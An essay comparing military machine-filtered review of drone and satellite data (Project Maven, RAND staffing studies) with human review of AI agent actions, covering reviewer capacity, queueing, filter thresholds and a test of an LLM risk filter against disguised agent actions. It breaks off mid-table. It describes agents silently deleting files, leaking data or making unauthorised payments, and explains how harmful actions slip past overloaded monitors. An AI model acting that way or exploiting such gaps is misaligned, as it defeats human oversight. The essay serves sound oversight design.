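# Military review of machine-filtered sensor data as a precedent for human oversight of AI agents

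## How armed forces came to review sensor data through machine filters

Armed forces collect far more video and imagery than their people can watch. Since 2017 the US military has used software to search some of this material first and mark what looks important, so analysts can focus on a fraction of it. Organisations that run AI agents (AI systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction) now have a similar problem, because their agents take more actions than anyone can review and a few of those actions may do harm.

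Two abbreviations recur in the military literature. ISR (intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance) is the collection and use of information about an area or an adversary. PED (processing, exploitation and dissemination) is the work of turning raw sensor data into reports and delivering them.

### One drone feed, from camera to report

RAND, which runs a research centre for the US Air Force, described the work of analysing aerial video in its 2012 report *The Future of Air Force Motion Imagery Exploitation*. A Reaper, a large remotely piloted aircraft, might circle over a road in Afghanistan while a ground commander waits to hear whether anyone is burying a bomb there. Its camera films in colour or infrared at 30 frames a second, but covers so little ground that people compare it to looking through a soda straw. Satellite links and fibre-optic cable carry the picture to a pilot and a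 sensor operator, who may be in Nevada. The sensor operator points the camera where the ground commander wants it.

The same network carries the video to the Distributed Common Ground System, a group of about a dozen Air Force sites around the world where the PED crews work. Processing converts the incoming data into a form that analysts can use, and exploitation is the analysis itself. One imagery analyst watches the feed continuously and calls out what happens, such as two men stopping a truck and starting to dig. The tactical communicator types this into the chat rooms that connect the crew with the pilot, the sensor operator and the troops on the ground. Analysts commonly took part in a dozen chat rooms at once.

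Dissemination begins with that message, because the live exchange with the troops is the main product. The written report comes later and mostly records the exchange. An imagery report editor assembles it, often from pasted chat text and screenshots. RAND's researchers saw how informal this could be when an analyst handed the editor a sketch on a sticky note to show which screenshots to use.

An imagery mission supervisor oversees the crew, and a mission operations commander above the supervisor runs the whole operation. Some crews also have a correlation analyst, who looks for chances to point one sensor at something that another has detected. The official standard was seven people per feed, but the larger sites more often had three or four. Aircraft flew in relays and crews worked in shifts to cover an area day and night, so a single patrol could need as many as 30 video analysts.

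### How collection outgrew analysis

Under this system every feed had its own crew, and nobody had to choose what to leave unwatched. This was practical while there were few feeds. When the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq began, the Air Force had only a handful of aircraft there that could send video. By the time of the RAND report it had hundreds, and the two wars produced more than 10,000 hours of video a month. The Air Force had planned to level off at 50 round-the-clock patrols by 2013, but a Pentagon review raised the goal to 65.

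More patrols required proportionally more crews, which was expensive but predictable. Wide-area sensors could raise staffing needs much faster, because each one could send many videos at once. Gorgon Stare filmed several square kilometres at once, at two frames a second, and could send ten or more separate video windows, each showing about as much ground as an ordinary drone camera. Its successor, ARGUS, had a 1.8-gigapixel camera and might send 65. If every window counted as a feed, the total would rise from fewer than 60 to nearly 4,000 by 2015. Under the official staffing rules, that many feeds would require 117,000 people, equal to a third of the active-duty Air Force.

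This was a projection, and RAND called it a fictitious "scare number". A section of wide-area footage with a low frame rate may not need as large a crew as a live drone feed. But RAND's more realistic crew sizes only halved the total, which was still more than anyone could have staffed. The report proposed that the Air Force stop tying a crew to each aircraft, organise analysts by area, and practise what it called "PED triage", sending people where the need was greatest. Software that monitored the feeds and alerted an analyst to the interesting parts looked more promising still, but it was not ready in 2012.

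In *On the Automation of Intelligence, Sensing, and Reconnaissance Systems in Low-UDR Operations*, Schaffner (2016) offered an explanation for why drone video had proved harder to automate than radar. In missile defence, the question is narrow, namely whether something is approaching, and a few radar pings can answer it. Drone video contains far more data, and analysts use it to answer an open-ended question about what people on the ground are doing and why. Schaffner, an engineer at Sandia National Laboratories, thought AI would be unable to handle this kind of question for the foreseeable future.

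Some drones in Iraq and Afghanistan filmed around the clock without anyone reviewing the footage, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a 2026 explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. This seems to conflict with RAND's statement that Air Force analysts had to watch all the video their aircraft collected. Part of the explanation may be that unreviewed footage was most common among the smaller tactical drones, which had the fewest analysts. Satellites added to the problem. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a commercial satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to look through a single day of the company's images.

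In June 2017 the defence news site C4ISRNet reported that Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, a senior defence intelligence official, had said that for the first time he could remember, PED (processing, exploitation and dissemination) was "the shortfall more so than the platforms themselves". The military had a greater shortage of people to look at the pictures than of aircraft and cameras.

### From a video filter to the Maven Smart System

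Shanahan was leading the Pentagon's attempt to fix this. Deputy Defense Secretary Bob Work had created the Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team, soon better known as Project Maven, in a memo of 28 April 2017. Its first job was to filter drone video from the campaign against the Islamic State group. Colonel Drew Cukor, the Marine officer who managed the project, explained the plan in Washington that June, according to C4ISRNet. The software would detect objects and draw boxes around them on the screen, classify each one with a name and a confidence score, and alert the analyst when a chosen kind of object appeared, such as a white pickup truck, which Cukor said forces around Mosul were chasing most.

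The plan avoided Schaffner's objection more than it answered it. Software would handle the narrow question of whether a frame contains a white pickup, which is much closer to the radar case, and people would still judge the open question of what the driver intends. Cukor hoped to go further, with software that could recognise activities, so that an analyst could go straight to everyone in a city who was digging a hole.

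Early progress was laborious because people had to annotate drone videos frame by frame to teach the software to follow vehicles across deserts, SpaceNews later reported. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested against its part in military AI. Palantir, a data-analysis company, replaced it and has been the main industry partner since.

The project grew beyond video largely through the XVIII Airborne Corps, an Army formation that deploys at short notice to crises abroad. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how the corps's Scarlet Dragon exercises brought soldiers and programmers together in 90-day cycles of development and testing. Together they made Maven's detections one part of the Maven Smart System, a larger piece of software for finding targets and assigning weapons to them. The Maven Smart System is the software people use, while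 "Project Maven" still refers to the wider programme, including the image-recognition models.

*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that the corps' first experiment with the system, in August 2020, did not go especially well. By 2022 the system was central to the corps' targeting. About 20 people using it matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had drawn on more than 2,000. Army leaders then aimed for 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds.

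That comparison is about staff and efficiency and does not show whether the choices were as good. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, found no evidence that Maven had made targeting more accurate or reduced harm.

In May 2024 Palantir won a five-year contract to extend Maven to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US operations around the world (Albon 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). A year later the system had 20,000 users. A Pentagon official told a conference that it had about 50,000 in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The war with Iran accounted for much of the rise. At the same conference, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that Maven had helped US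 forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. In October the Marine Corps opened the system to all its commands (Terrill 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). By then Maven also had uses beyond targeting, including logistics, readiness and budgeting (Edwards 2026, *Cameron Stanley*).

### What a user sees, and where a person confirms a label

Users of the Maven Smart System work from a map that draws on many data feeds, including drone video, satellite images, radar and intercepted signals. The command responsible for the Middle East had 179 feeds in 2024, and the number has grown since. Before the system existed, an analyst might have walked between terminals collecting printouts. Cukor has estimated that people spent 97% of their time gathering the data and 3% analysing it.

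When an image-recognition model finds a possible target in a drone or satellite feed, a yellow box appears around the object. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, as described by CSIS, the user selects the detection and gets a set of aircraft or other weapons that could strike it, with the time, distance and fuel each would need. The user picks one, orders the strike and watches the result on a live feed, all in the same program.

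People are involved at several points in this process. An analyst first confirms or rejects the label, for example by checking whether the object in the yellow box is really a missile launcher. According to Probasco, the software then passes the case from analysts to the decision-makers who choose targets, then to the units that fire, and back to analysts who assess the damage. The label check matters most for the later steps, because a commander who approves a strike relies on someone having checked the label properly. CSIS describes this check as quick and straightforward. Whether its speed is an advantage depends on how often the label is wrong and whether the analyst has time to find out.

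A person does not confirm everything the machines produce. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which has produced image-recognition models for Maven, labels some of its products "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence). Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then the agency's director, said in June 2025 that "no human hands" took part in putting out those products, Breaking Defense reported.

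The filter's output has itself grown large enough to need filtering. A few weeks earlier Whitworth had said that the agency was using AI to help sift the millions of detections it received each day, according to MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says* (2025). Large language models can do a similar job inside the Maven Smart System. Sean Batir, formerly Maven's chief technology officer at the NGA, has described them taking in thousands of detections from the image-recognition models and looking for patterns over time. An analyst who works from their summaries relies on one program to pick out objects in the video and another to select among those objects.

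### The same problem with AI agents

An AI agent fixing a fault in a company's software might open a few hundred files, search the web, run commands and rewrite code within minutes. Nearly every step is harmless, but occasionally an agent may delete files without telling anyone, send private data outside the organisation or make a payment that nobody authorised. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) observes that agents generate these steps faster than people can meaningfully review them. Many systems respond by asking the user to approve actions one at a time, but users who receive enough requests stop paying close attention to what they approve.

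The standard remedy, keeping a "human in the loop", is partly a military idea. Mitchell and colleagues trace the phrase to three fields. In aviation, the human was meant to prevent unintended harm. In the debate over autonomous weapons, the human authorised consequential actions. In machine learning, the human gave feedback that developers used to train the system further. People who supervise AI agents now have all three jobs, often alongside their own work.

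In both settings, an automatic system selects which items from the stream people will see. Any such system is a *filter*, and an item it sends to a person is a *flagged item*. Four more terms let us measure how well the arrangement works.

- A **miss** is a harmful or important item that gets through, whether the filter failed to flag it or a reviewer looked at it and let it pass.
- A **false alarm** is a harmless item that the filter flags.
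- The **base rate** is the share of all items that are harmful or important.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged items that are truly harmful or important.

An invented example shows how they fit together. An organisation's agents take 1,000,000 actions a day, of which 100 are harmful. Its filter catches 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. For simplicity, each action is one item that a reviewer could judge on its own. On an average day the actions divide as follows.

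| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 (misses) | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,999 (false alarms) | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| All actions | 10,089 | 989,911 | 1,000,000 |

The base rate is 100 in 1,000,000, or 0.01%. The filter catches nine in ten harmful actions and wrongly flags only one in a hundred harmless ones, but its precision is 90 out of 10,089, or just under 0.9%. A reviewer will therefore go through about 112 flagged items for each harmful one. Precision is this low because harmless actions outnumber harmful ones by almost 10,000 to one, so the 1% of harmless actions flagged by mistake far outnumber the 90 harmful actions caught.

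The ten misses in the table are only the harmful actions that the filter failed to flag. Each of the 90 harmful actions it flags also becomes a miss if the reviewer approves it. The organisation has ten reviewers to judge the 10,089 flagged items, and each spends six hours a day reviewing.

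## Working out how many items people can review

If a reviewer needs two minutes to judge whether an agent should have run a command or sent a file, the day's 10,089 flagged items take 336 hours to review. One reviewer gets through 180 items in six hours, so the organisation, which has ten reviewers, needs 57.

If the ten reviewers kept to two minutes an item, they would finish 1,800 items a day and leave 8,289 unreviewed. Taking items in random order and never making a mistake, they would find about 16 of the 90 harmful actions that the filter had flagged. After five days the backlog would hold 41,445 items, or 23 days' work. They could instead clear the whole list every day, but they would then have 21 seconds for each item. The records would look much better, because every item would carry a reviewer's decision.

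Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, puts the comparison into a short formula. Reviewers can only do the job properly if

V × L ≤ C

where V is the number of items that arrive in a period, L is the reviewer time that one item needs for a proper check, and C is the reviewer time available. Naito calls V × L the supervisory load. In the example the load is 20,178 minutes a day and the capacity is 3,600, so the ten reviewers have 5.6 times as much work as they can do.

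V is easy to count, but L is harder to measure because a reviewer can always finish sooner by checking less. An organisation that takes L from its own logs may only be measuring how rushed its reviewers are. Naito cites evidence from patent offices that examiners searched less and granted more patents after promotions that cut the hours allotted to each application. The patents they granted were also less valid on average. C is uncertain too, and six hours a day may be too high, since people watching video tend to do worse in the second hour than in the first.

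Naito developed the formula for patent offices, courts and journals, and describes it as an uncalibrated hypothesis. The arithmetic applies equally well to AI agents, but it does not show how fast review quality falls once the load exceeds capacity.

Satellite imagery is an extreme case. Maxar estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to look through a day of its images. Because another 85 years of work arrives every day, keeping up would take a permanent staff of about 31,000. CSIS reported the estimate without giving a viewing speed, and much of the imagery presumably shows sea or empty land that nobody needs to inspect. But even if analysts could safely ignore 99% of it, reviewing the rest would still take about 310 of them.

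### What happens as the load nears capacity

Fifty-seven reviewers could judge 10,260 items a day, just enough for the average of 10,089. A day with 2% more flags than usual would leave some items unreviewed. Items would also have to wait during the day, because they do not arrive evenly.

Queueing theory gives a rough idea of how long. The simplest textbook model has one reviewer, items that arrive at random, and review times that vary widely around an average. The average wait before review begins is then

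average review time × busy share ÷ (1 − busy share)

where the busy share is the fraction of the reviewer's time that the work takes up. With two-minute reviews the waits are as follows.

| Busy share | Average wait before review begins |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 minutes |
| 70% | 4 minutes 40 seconds |
| 90% | 18 minutes |
| 95% | 38 minutes |
| 99% | 3 hours 18 minutes |

At 100% the queue keeps growing. Waits rise so steeply because a reviewer who is idle in a quiet spell cannot use that time on the items that arrive in a busy one.

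Sharing a queue greatly shortens waits. In the same model, if ten reviewers are each busy 90% of the time and draw from one list, a new item waits about 80 seconds on average. If each reviewer has a separate list, the average wait is 18 minutes. A difficult item on a separate list delays everything behind it, but with a shared list another reviewer is usually free soon to take the next item.

The model assumes that people work equally well however busy they are, which is optimistic. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite several studies in which operators did significantly worse once tasks took up more than 70% of their time. Donmez, Nehme and Cummings (2010) found that busier operators also left their unmanned vehicles waiting longer. If the six hours of review in the example come out of an eight-hour shift, the reviewers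 are busy 75% of the time. Keeping them at 70% would take 61 people instead of 57. This assumes that the 70% threshold, which comes from research on people controlling vehicles, also holds for people approving agents' actions.

### How many machines one person can supervise

Researchers who study robots and drones usually count machines instead of items. They call the number of machines that one person can handle the *fan-out*. Olsen and Wood (2004), in *Fan-out*, defined it as

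fan-out = activity time ÷ interaction time

Activity time is how long a machine keeps making useful progress after an instruction, and interaction time is how long a person needs to deal with the machine. A car makes progress only while someone is steering it, so the two times are about equal and nobody can drive two cars at once. A factory robot that runs for months after a day of setup has a very large fan-out.

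Cummings and Mitchell start from a closely related version:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a person can ignore a machine before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Suppose an agent works for 20 minutes between approval requests, and each request takes two minutes to judge. The fan-out, or the number of such agents one person could supervise, is 20 ÷ 2 + 1 = 11. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) reports a similar limit from earlier research, eight to twelve robots per operator.

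The figure of 11 was calculated as if no agent ever has to wait, and Cummings and Mitchell ran an experiment to find out how much waiting matters. Twelve people each supervised four simulated drones on a mission to destroy air defences. They did two half-hour sessions, one with seven events that forced a change of plan and one with 13. Once an operator turned to a drone that needed help, finding and sending a solution took 82 seconds on average. A drone that had to queue behind another waited 35 seconds. Delays were longest, averaging 264 seconds, when the operator had not noticed that a drone needed help.

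The revised formula includes the last two delays as waiting time:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

For the busier session, this lowered the predicted capacity by 36% to 67%, depending on how much the software helped. If each request in the agent example waits three minutes, one person's limit falls from 11 agents to 5.

The smallest drop, 36%, came with software that armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds. People struggled most with a version that highlighted busy periods ahead and recommended schedule changes, because they focused on perfecting the schedule and lost track of the drones. Only three people used each version, so these results are rough. The veto version shows a limit of the formula, which calculates how many machines a person can keep working acceptably. A short veto window raises that number but may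 let more bad decisions through. The formula may miss them, because a harmful action does not necessarily slow an agent down.

Olsen and Wood found other reasons why simple estimates are too high. They first measured neglect time by leaving a simulated robot alone until it got stuck or reached its goal. Real users stepped in earlier, because they saw trouble coming or did not trust the robot. Interaction time also tends to grow with the number of robots, because before solving a problem and giving a command, the user has to work out which robot needs attention and recall what it was doing. Beyond some point extra robots add nothing, and they can reduce what the whole team achieves if they keep needing attention.

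*Reverse to Advance* (2026), a study of robot training, calculated that ten robots would take up between 8.5% and 31% of one operator's time on average, depending on the task. It warned that such averages put no limit on how many alerts could arrive at once or on waiting times.

*FleetScape* (2026), which tested a new display for controlling drone fleets, used the formula more cautiously. In pilot studies, each drone needed attention about every 263 seconds, and taking manual control took about 38 seconds, including five to grasp the situation. The researchers used estimates like these to choose fleets of five, ten and 15 drones, then tested how well people coped with each. An organisation could set the number of agents per supervisor in the same way, using the formula for a first estimate and then testing numbers above and below it.

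### Staffing an area instead of an aircraft

In 2012, RAND proposed organising Air Force analysts by area, an arrangement much like a shared queue. When every aircraft has its own crew, analysts watching an empty road cannot easily help colleagues who are following a firefight. Under the proposal, a small crew for each area would handle everything that needed a live response, and a pool of analysts at the same site would do work that could wait hours or days. The area supervisor would call people from the pool when the load rose and send them back when it fell. The supervisor would also choose which video to watch live, and analysts would go through the rest later, mostly in fast-forward.

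To show how this might work, RAND wrote a 24-hour scenario loosely based on operations near Baghdad in 2006. The size of the area crew changes as follows.

| Time | What happens | Crew |
|---|---|---|
| 00:00 | One Reaper watches the area | 5 |
| 04:00 | A radar aircraft begins watching the river | 6 |
| 06:00 | Troops set up a patrol base | 7 |
| 07:00 | The base is in place | 6 |
| 10:00 | A second Reaper arrives with a wide-area camera, and a team starts clearing a road of bombs | 8 |
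| 12:00 | A second team starts on another road | 10 |
| 13:00 | The radar picks up a vehicle near the river, and a patrol investigates | 12 |
| 14:00 | The patrol finishes | 10 |
| 16:00 | The radar aircraft leaves | 9 |
| 16:30 | Troops report mortar fire, and two patrols go after the source | 14 |
| 18:00 | The roads are clear and the extra analysts have returned to the pool | 5 |

The crew averages about seven people over the day but needs 14 at its peak, during the mortar attack. A permanent crew large enough for the attack would therefore be twice the size needed in an average hour.

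Organising the analysts by area also gave continuity. At 13:00 the first Reaper leaves the patrol base to follow the patrol along the river, and a camera on the second Reaper takes over at the base. The same analysts watch the base throughout, because they are assigned to that place whichever aircraft supplies the picture.

RAND offered the scenario as an illustration and did not test it. The analysts who join at 16:30 must already be on duty somewhere, so the saving depends on their having other work that can wait and on different areas not having emergencies at the same time. RAND did not work out how large the pool should be, which would first require staffing standards for each kind of mission. It rejected the cheaper option of giving each analyst several live feeds because experiments with prison cameras had shown that people watching several screens missed more.

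Organisations that run agents could use the same arrangement. One group of reviewers might handle every urgent request about payments, whichever agent sent it, and would learn what a normal payment looks like. The group could check completed low-risk actions during quiet periods and stop when urgent requests built up.

### Twenty people in place of two thousand

Pooling makes better use of the people available, while the Maven Smart System reportedly reduces the number needed. About 20 people using it reportedly matched an Iraq war targeting cell of more than 2,000. Probasco based this account on interviews and a development exercise that the research team attended in June 2023, so it compares performance in exercises with performance in a war.

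The Army's goal is 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. Twenty people have a combined 72,000 seconds in an hour, or 72 person-seconds for each decision. If each decision required four of them, say one to check the label, one to check the location, one to approve the target and one to assign a weapon, each person would have an average of 18 seconds. A cell of 2,000 working at the same rate would have two person-hours for each decision.

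Probasco does not say that the 20 people reached 1,000 decisions an hour, or that the Army would give the job to so few. The goal also counts decisions to dismiss a target, some of which may be easy. If 900 of the 1,000 were dismissals that took 20 person-seconds each, the team would have nine person-minutes for each of the other 100. Whether an average of 72 seconds is enough depends on how many cases are difficult and whether the team can recognise them quickly.

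Whether saving time reduces scrutiny also depends on how the time was saved. Software can remove work, for example by bringing together data that people used to collect by hand, or it can leave people with less time to make the same judgement. CSIS reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said targeting used to involve eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them. Using one program instead saves a great deal of time and need not reduce scrutiny if analysts learned little of value from moving the data.

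Colonel Cukor estimated that gathering data took up 97% of people's time. If that was true of the Iraq cell, and software removed all the gathering, the remaining analysis would still occupy 60 of the 2,000 people. A team of 20 would have to do that analysis in a third of the time, unless software had taken over some of it, as it probably had, since Maven detects objects and suggests weapons. This suggests that removing the gathering does not account for the whole reduction, although the figure of 60 is only a rough guide because Cukor was speaking loosely about analysts in general.

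Wartime figures do not show how many items a person can review. CSIS reports that the system helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, ten times what had been possible before. That is one target every 86 seconds, but CSIS does not say how many people checked them, so the time spent on each is unknown. CSIS also argues that the system speeds up decisions without any loss of rigour, but it does not report the evidence needed to show this, which is how long analysts spent on each label before and after the change and how many wrong labels they caught.

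The same distinction applies to reviewing agents. A reviewer might spend 90 seconds of the two minutes finding the user's original request, the agent's earlier steps and the contents of a file. Software that shows all of this on one screen lets the reviewer decide just as carefully in 30 seconds. A 30-second limit without such software would force the reviewer to decide before seeing most of this information.

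### Choosing between more people and less work

The ten reviewers in the example have 5.6 times as much work as they can do. Any one of four remedies could close the gap by itself, but only with a drastic change.

| Remedy | Change needed if used alone | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Add people | 57 reviewers instead of 10 | Wages, and further hiring as the agents do more |
| Slow the source | 178,000 actions a day instead of 1,000,000 | 82% of the agents' work |
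| Simplify each judgement | 21 seconds an item instead of two minutes | Poorer decisions, unless software removes the work |
| Cut the flags | 0.17% of harmless actions flagged instead of 1% | Possibly more missed harmful actions |

Combining these changes is far easier, because their effects multiply. With 20 reviewers and half as many false alarms, reviewers could spend 85 seconds on each item. Better software might well save the other 35 seconds per item.

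Hiring more reviewers is the simplest remedy, but it helps only temporarily if the agents' work keeps growing. Naito calculates that if the load grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers delays the overload by only 2.6 years. Even a permanent 95% cut in the load delays it by 11.4 years. With 30% annual growth, the 57 reviewers in the example would fall behind after about three weeks.

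Naito proposes limiting the work that enters review. The argument concerns institutions such as patent offices, which cannot control how many applications the public sends. An organisation running its own AI agents can limit the work more easily, because it can slow its agents down whenever it likes.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report funded by the Australian government, recommends that organisations set a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer in advance, with separate limits for different levels of risk. When the load passes the limit, the system must slow the agents, pause the low-priority ones or bring in more reviewers. To tell when reviewers are nearing the limit, the organisation would track how long requests wait, how many each reviewer approves an hour, how long reviewers spend on each, and how often they overrule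 the agent. The report gives no figure for the limit, so each organisation would have to find its own. In the example, with a limit of 180 items per reviewer, agents working steadily from midnight would use up the day's review capacity soon after four in the morning.

Some items take much longer to review than others, so Naito proposes capping the hours reviewers spend rather than the number of items they review. During a run of difficult cases, reviewers finish fewer items and have no reason to rush. This protects the quality of review but doesn't help the people waiting. If work keeps arriving faster than reviewers can finish it, the backlog will keep growing, so the organisation still has to restrict what joins the queue.

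If an agent must wait for approval, a long review queue slows its work, because a paused agent makes no further requests. *Reverse to Advance* suggests a similar arrangement for robots, in which only the robot that needs help stops and the others continue. The drawback is delay, and users may press for quicker approvals. If the agent carries on and a person reviews its actions afterwards, nothing limits the backlog, and the damage from a harmful action may be days old by the time a reviewer reaches it.

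Simplifying the judgement is the remedy that needs the fewest resources when it removes unnecessary searching and reading. Reid and colleagues recommend tools that search, group and summarise the records of what agents did. Grouping can save the most time, just as an operator saves time by giving one command to a group of robots. If 200 agents ask to install the same update, one careful decision could cover them all. But the software must correctly identify the requests as the same, because one approval would also let through any that differed.

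The last remedy is to send people fewer items. An organisation can improve the filter and choose its threshold, but it can also decide that some flagged actions do not need a person. Reid and colleagues would let automatic rules handle low-risk actions that are easy to reverse. People would still judge actions that are irreversible, high-impact or new, that affect the outside world, or about which the system has low confidence. If four in five flagged items fell into the low-risk group, the ten reviewers would have 107 seconds for each remaining item, close to the two minutes they need.

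The organisation would then rely on automatic rules for about 8,000 flagged actions a day, and no one would check a harmful action wrongly classed as low-risk. A 2026 opinion article in The Cipher Brief, mainly about military and cyber operations, recommends slowing a system or narrowing its scope until people can verify its decisions, or else admitting that the decisions are autonomous and designing the safeguards to match. Under the second option, the organisation would record the 8,000 actions as automatic decisions and have a reliable way to reverse them.

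## Deciding what the filter sends to people

Sending reviewers fewer items is cheaper than hiring 47 more reviewers, but some suspicious actions then go ahead without anyone checking them. How many depends on how the organisation sets its filter.

Most filters give each item a score. A filter for agent actions might give 2 out of 100 to reading a public web page and 96 to sending a customer list to an unknown address. Deleting a folder might score 55, because agents often delete temporary files but occasionally delete something irreplaceable. The organisation picks a threshold, and the filter sends a person every item that scores at or above it. A reviewer would see the folder deletion if the threshold were 50 but not if it were 60.

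Some harmless actions score higher than some harmful ones, so no threshold separates the two completely. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful actions but causes more false alarms. Only a better filter can reduce both missed harmful actions and false alarms.

### A stricter filter can stop more harm

Suppose the organisation in the example raises the threshold, so that its filter catches 70% of harmful actions instead of 90%, but flags 0.1% of harmless ones instead of 1%.

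| | Looser setting | Stricter setting |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions flagged | 90 | 70 |
| Harmless actions flagged | 9,999 | 1,000 |
| All flagged items | 10,089 | 1,070 |
| Precision | 0.9% | 6.5% |
| Review time per item | 21 seconds | 2 minutes |
| Share of flagged harmful actions that reviewers catch (assumed) | 50% | 90% |
| Harmful actions stopped | 45 | 63 |

The stricter filter misses 20 more harmful actions, but the organisation stops 18 more harmful actions overall because its reviewers have enough time to check each one they receive. This result depends on the two catch rates, which are assumptions. If reviewers spending 21 seconds on each action could catch more than 70% of the harmful ones, the looser setting would be better.

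The looser setting also catches fewer additional harmful items than its average precision suggests. It flags 9,019 items that the stricter setting leaves out, and only 20 of them are harmful, or one in 451. Among the 1,070 items that both settings flag, about one in 15 is harmful.

At two minutes an item, the stricter setting uses 36 of the 60 available reviewer hours. In the remaining time, the reviewers could check the 730 items that scored just below the threshold. If those items were no riskier than the average of the 9,019, they would include one or two harmful actions. They would probably include more if higher scores indicate higher risk. The reviewers could instead use the time to check a sample of what the filter left out.

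### Why most flags are false

The effect of the base rate on precision is easiest to calculate with odds:

odds that a flagged item is harmful = odds that any item is harmful × (catch rate ÷ false-alarm rate)

Here the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that the filter flags. In the example, the odds that any given action is harmful are 1 to 9,999. The looser setting multiplies these odds by 90 (90% ÷ 1%), so the odds that a flagged action is harmful are 1 to 111. The stricter setting multiplies them by 700, to about 1 to 14. For half of all flags to be correct, the filter would have to multiply the odds by about 10,000. If it still caught 90% of harmful actions, it could flag only one harmless action in 11,000.

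If one action in ten were harmful, the same filter at the looser setting would have a precision of 91%. A filter can therefore be good enough where harmful actions are common but nearly useless where they are rare.

Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg journalist who wrote the 2026 book *Project Maven*, said in an interview that some in the US military would accept a weaker algorithm at sea than in a city (Bateman and Manson, 2026, *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine*). They argue that in a war with China, civilian ships would have had time to leave the area, so nearly everything still there would be hostile. The algorithm would only need to detect that something was there, not tell one ship from another.

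Mistakes may also do less harm at sea. In another interview, *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), Manson said that a weapon that misses at sea hits water, while one that misses in a city hits civilians. But this argument assumes that the civilian ships have left. If some stayed because their crews never heard the warning or could not move, a filter that cannot tell ships apart would flag them too.

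### How costly a miss has to be

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, quantified these losses for AI coding agents. The filter either lets an action go ahead or sends it to a person, and Turan assigned a loss to each possible outcome.

| What the action really is | Cost if it goes ahead | Cost if a person reviews it |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | 1 |
| Needs approval | 5 | 0 |
| Should be blocked | 50 | 1 |

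Turan chose these figures to represent the view that a bad miss is catastrophic while a false alarm is annoying. Suppose an action is either safe or should be blocked. Sending it to a person carries a penalty of 1 in either case, while letting it go ahead carries a penalty of 50 if it should have been blocked. Review is therefore worthwhile when the chance that the action should be blocked exceeds 1 in 50, or 2%.

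By that standard, the 1,070 items flagged at the stricter setting are worth reviewing as a group, since 6.5% of them are harmful. Only 0.2% of the other 9,019 are harmful, so they are not worth reviewing unless a miss costs more than about 450 times as much as a review. A miss could easily cost that much if the agent can delete a customer database, but would do so much less often if it drafts internal memos, so an organisation may want a different threshold for each kind of action.

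The rule assumes that each review adds the same burden and always works. Neither assumption holds once reviewers are overloaded, because each extra item takes time away from the others.

### Testing a filter on 125 agent actions

Turan, an independent researcher, also tested a filter on 125 actions that a coding agent might take. Turan labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block.

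Most of the cases were deliberately difficult. Fifty-four were ambiguous, such as installing a software package. Twenty-three were disguised or adversarial, including an encoded deletion command. Twelve looked alarming but were harmless, such as deleting a folder of packages that a programmer can easily download again. Fixed rules scored the clear cases, and a language model, Anthropic's Claude Haiku, gave the others a risk score from 0 to 100.

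The filter did badly because it could catch every dangerous action only by also sending people nearly every safe one. Under the cost table, the best policy was to send people almost everything. Claude Sonnet, a stronger model, could safely let through without review only a small group of actions with the lowest scores.

The mix of actions explains part of this result. Two-thirds of the actions in Turan's test needed approval or blocking, while only one in 10,000 is harmful in the invented example. Reviewing all 125 actions would incur 73 penalty points by the table's scoring, against 1,810 for letting them all go ahead, so even a much better filter would send most of them to people. The test shows that this filter could not sort hard cases reliably, but it gives little idea of how many false alarms the filter would raise in ordinary work, when most actions are routine.

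Turan also examined whether reviewers would agree on which actions are risky. A language model played three reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance. Their agreement, measured with Fleiss' kappa, was 0.52, which is usually considered moderate. Kappa is 0 when reviewers agree as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 of the 125 actions safe, and the cautious one called only 45 safe. The majority view matched Turan's own labels 74% of the time.

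Real people might agree more or less often than this. But any disagreement affects the filter's measured performance, because a catch rate of 90% means the filter caught 90% of the actions that somebody labelled harmful. Under the cautious persona's labels, 80 of the 125 actions would need a person's attention, compared with only 38 under the pragmatic persona's. An organisation could reduce the problem by writing down which risks it accepts before it measures its filter, though borderline cases would remain.

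### When reviewing everything is less safe

Turan then simulated a reviewer who gets tired. The reviewer catches every dangerous action until reaching a set capacity. After that, the chance of catching one falls by two percentage points with each further item, down to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25, for example, the chance reaches that minimum at the 65th item.

Dangerous actions can now get through if the filter lets them go ahead or the tired reviewer approves them. Turan tried different thresholds to find the one that let the fewest dangerous actions through.

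| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to review | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
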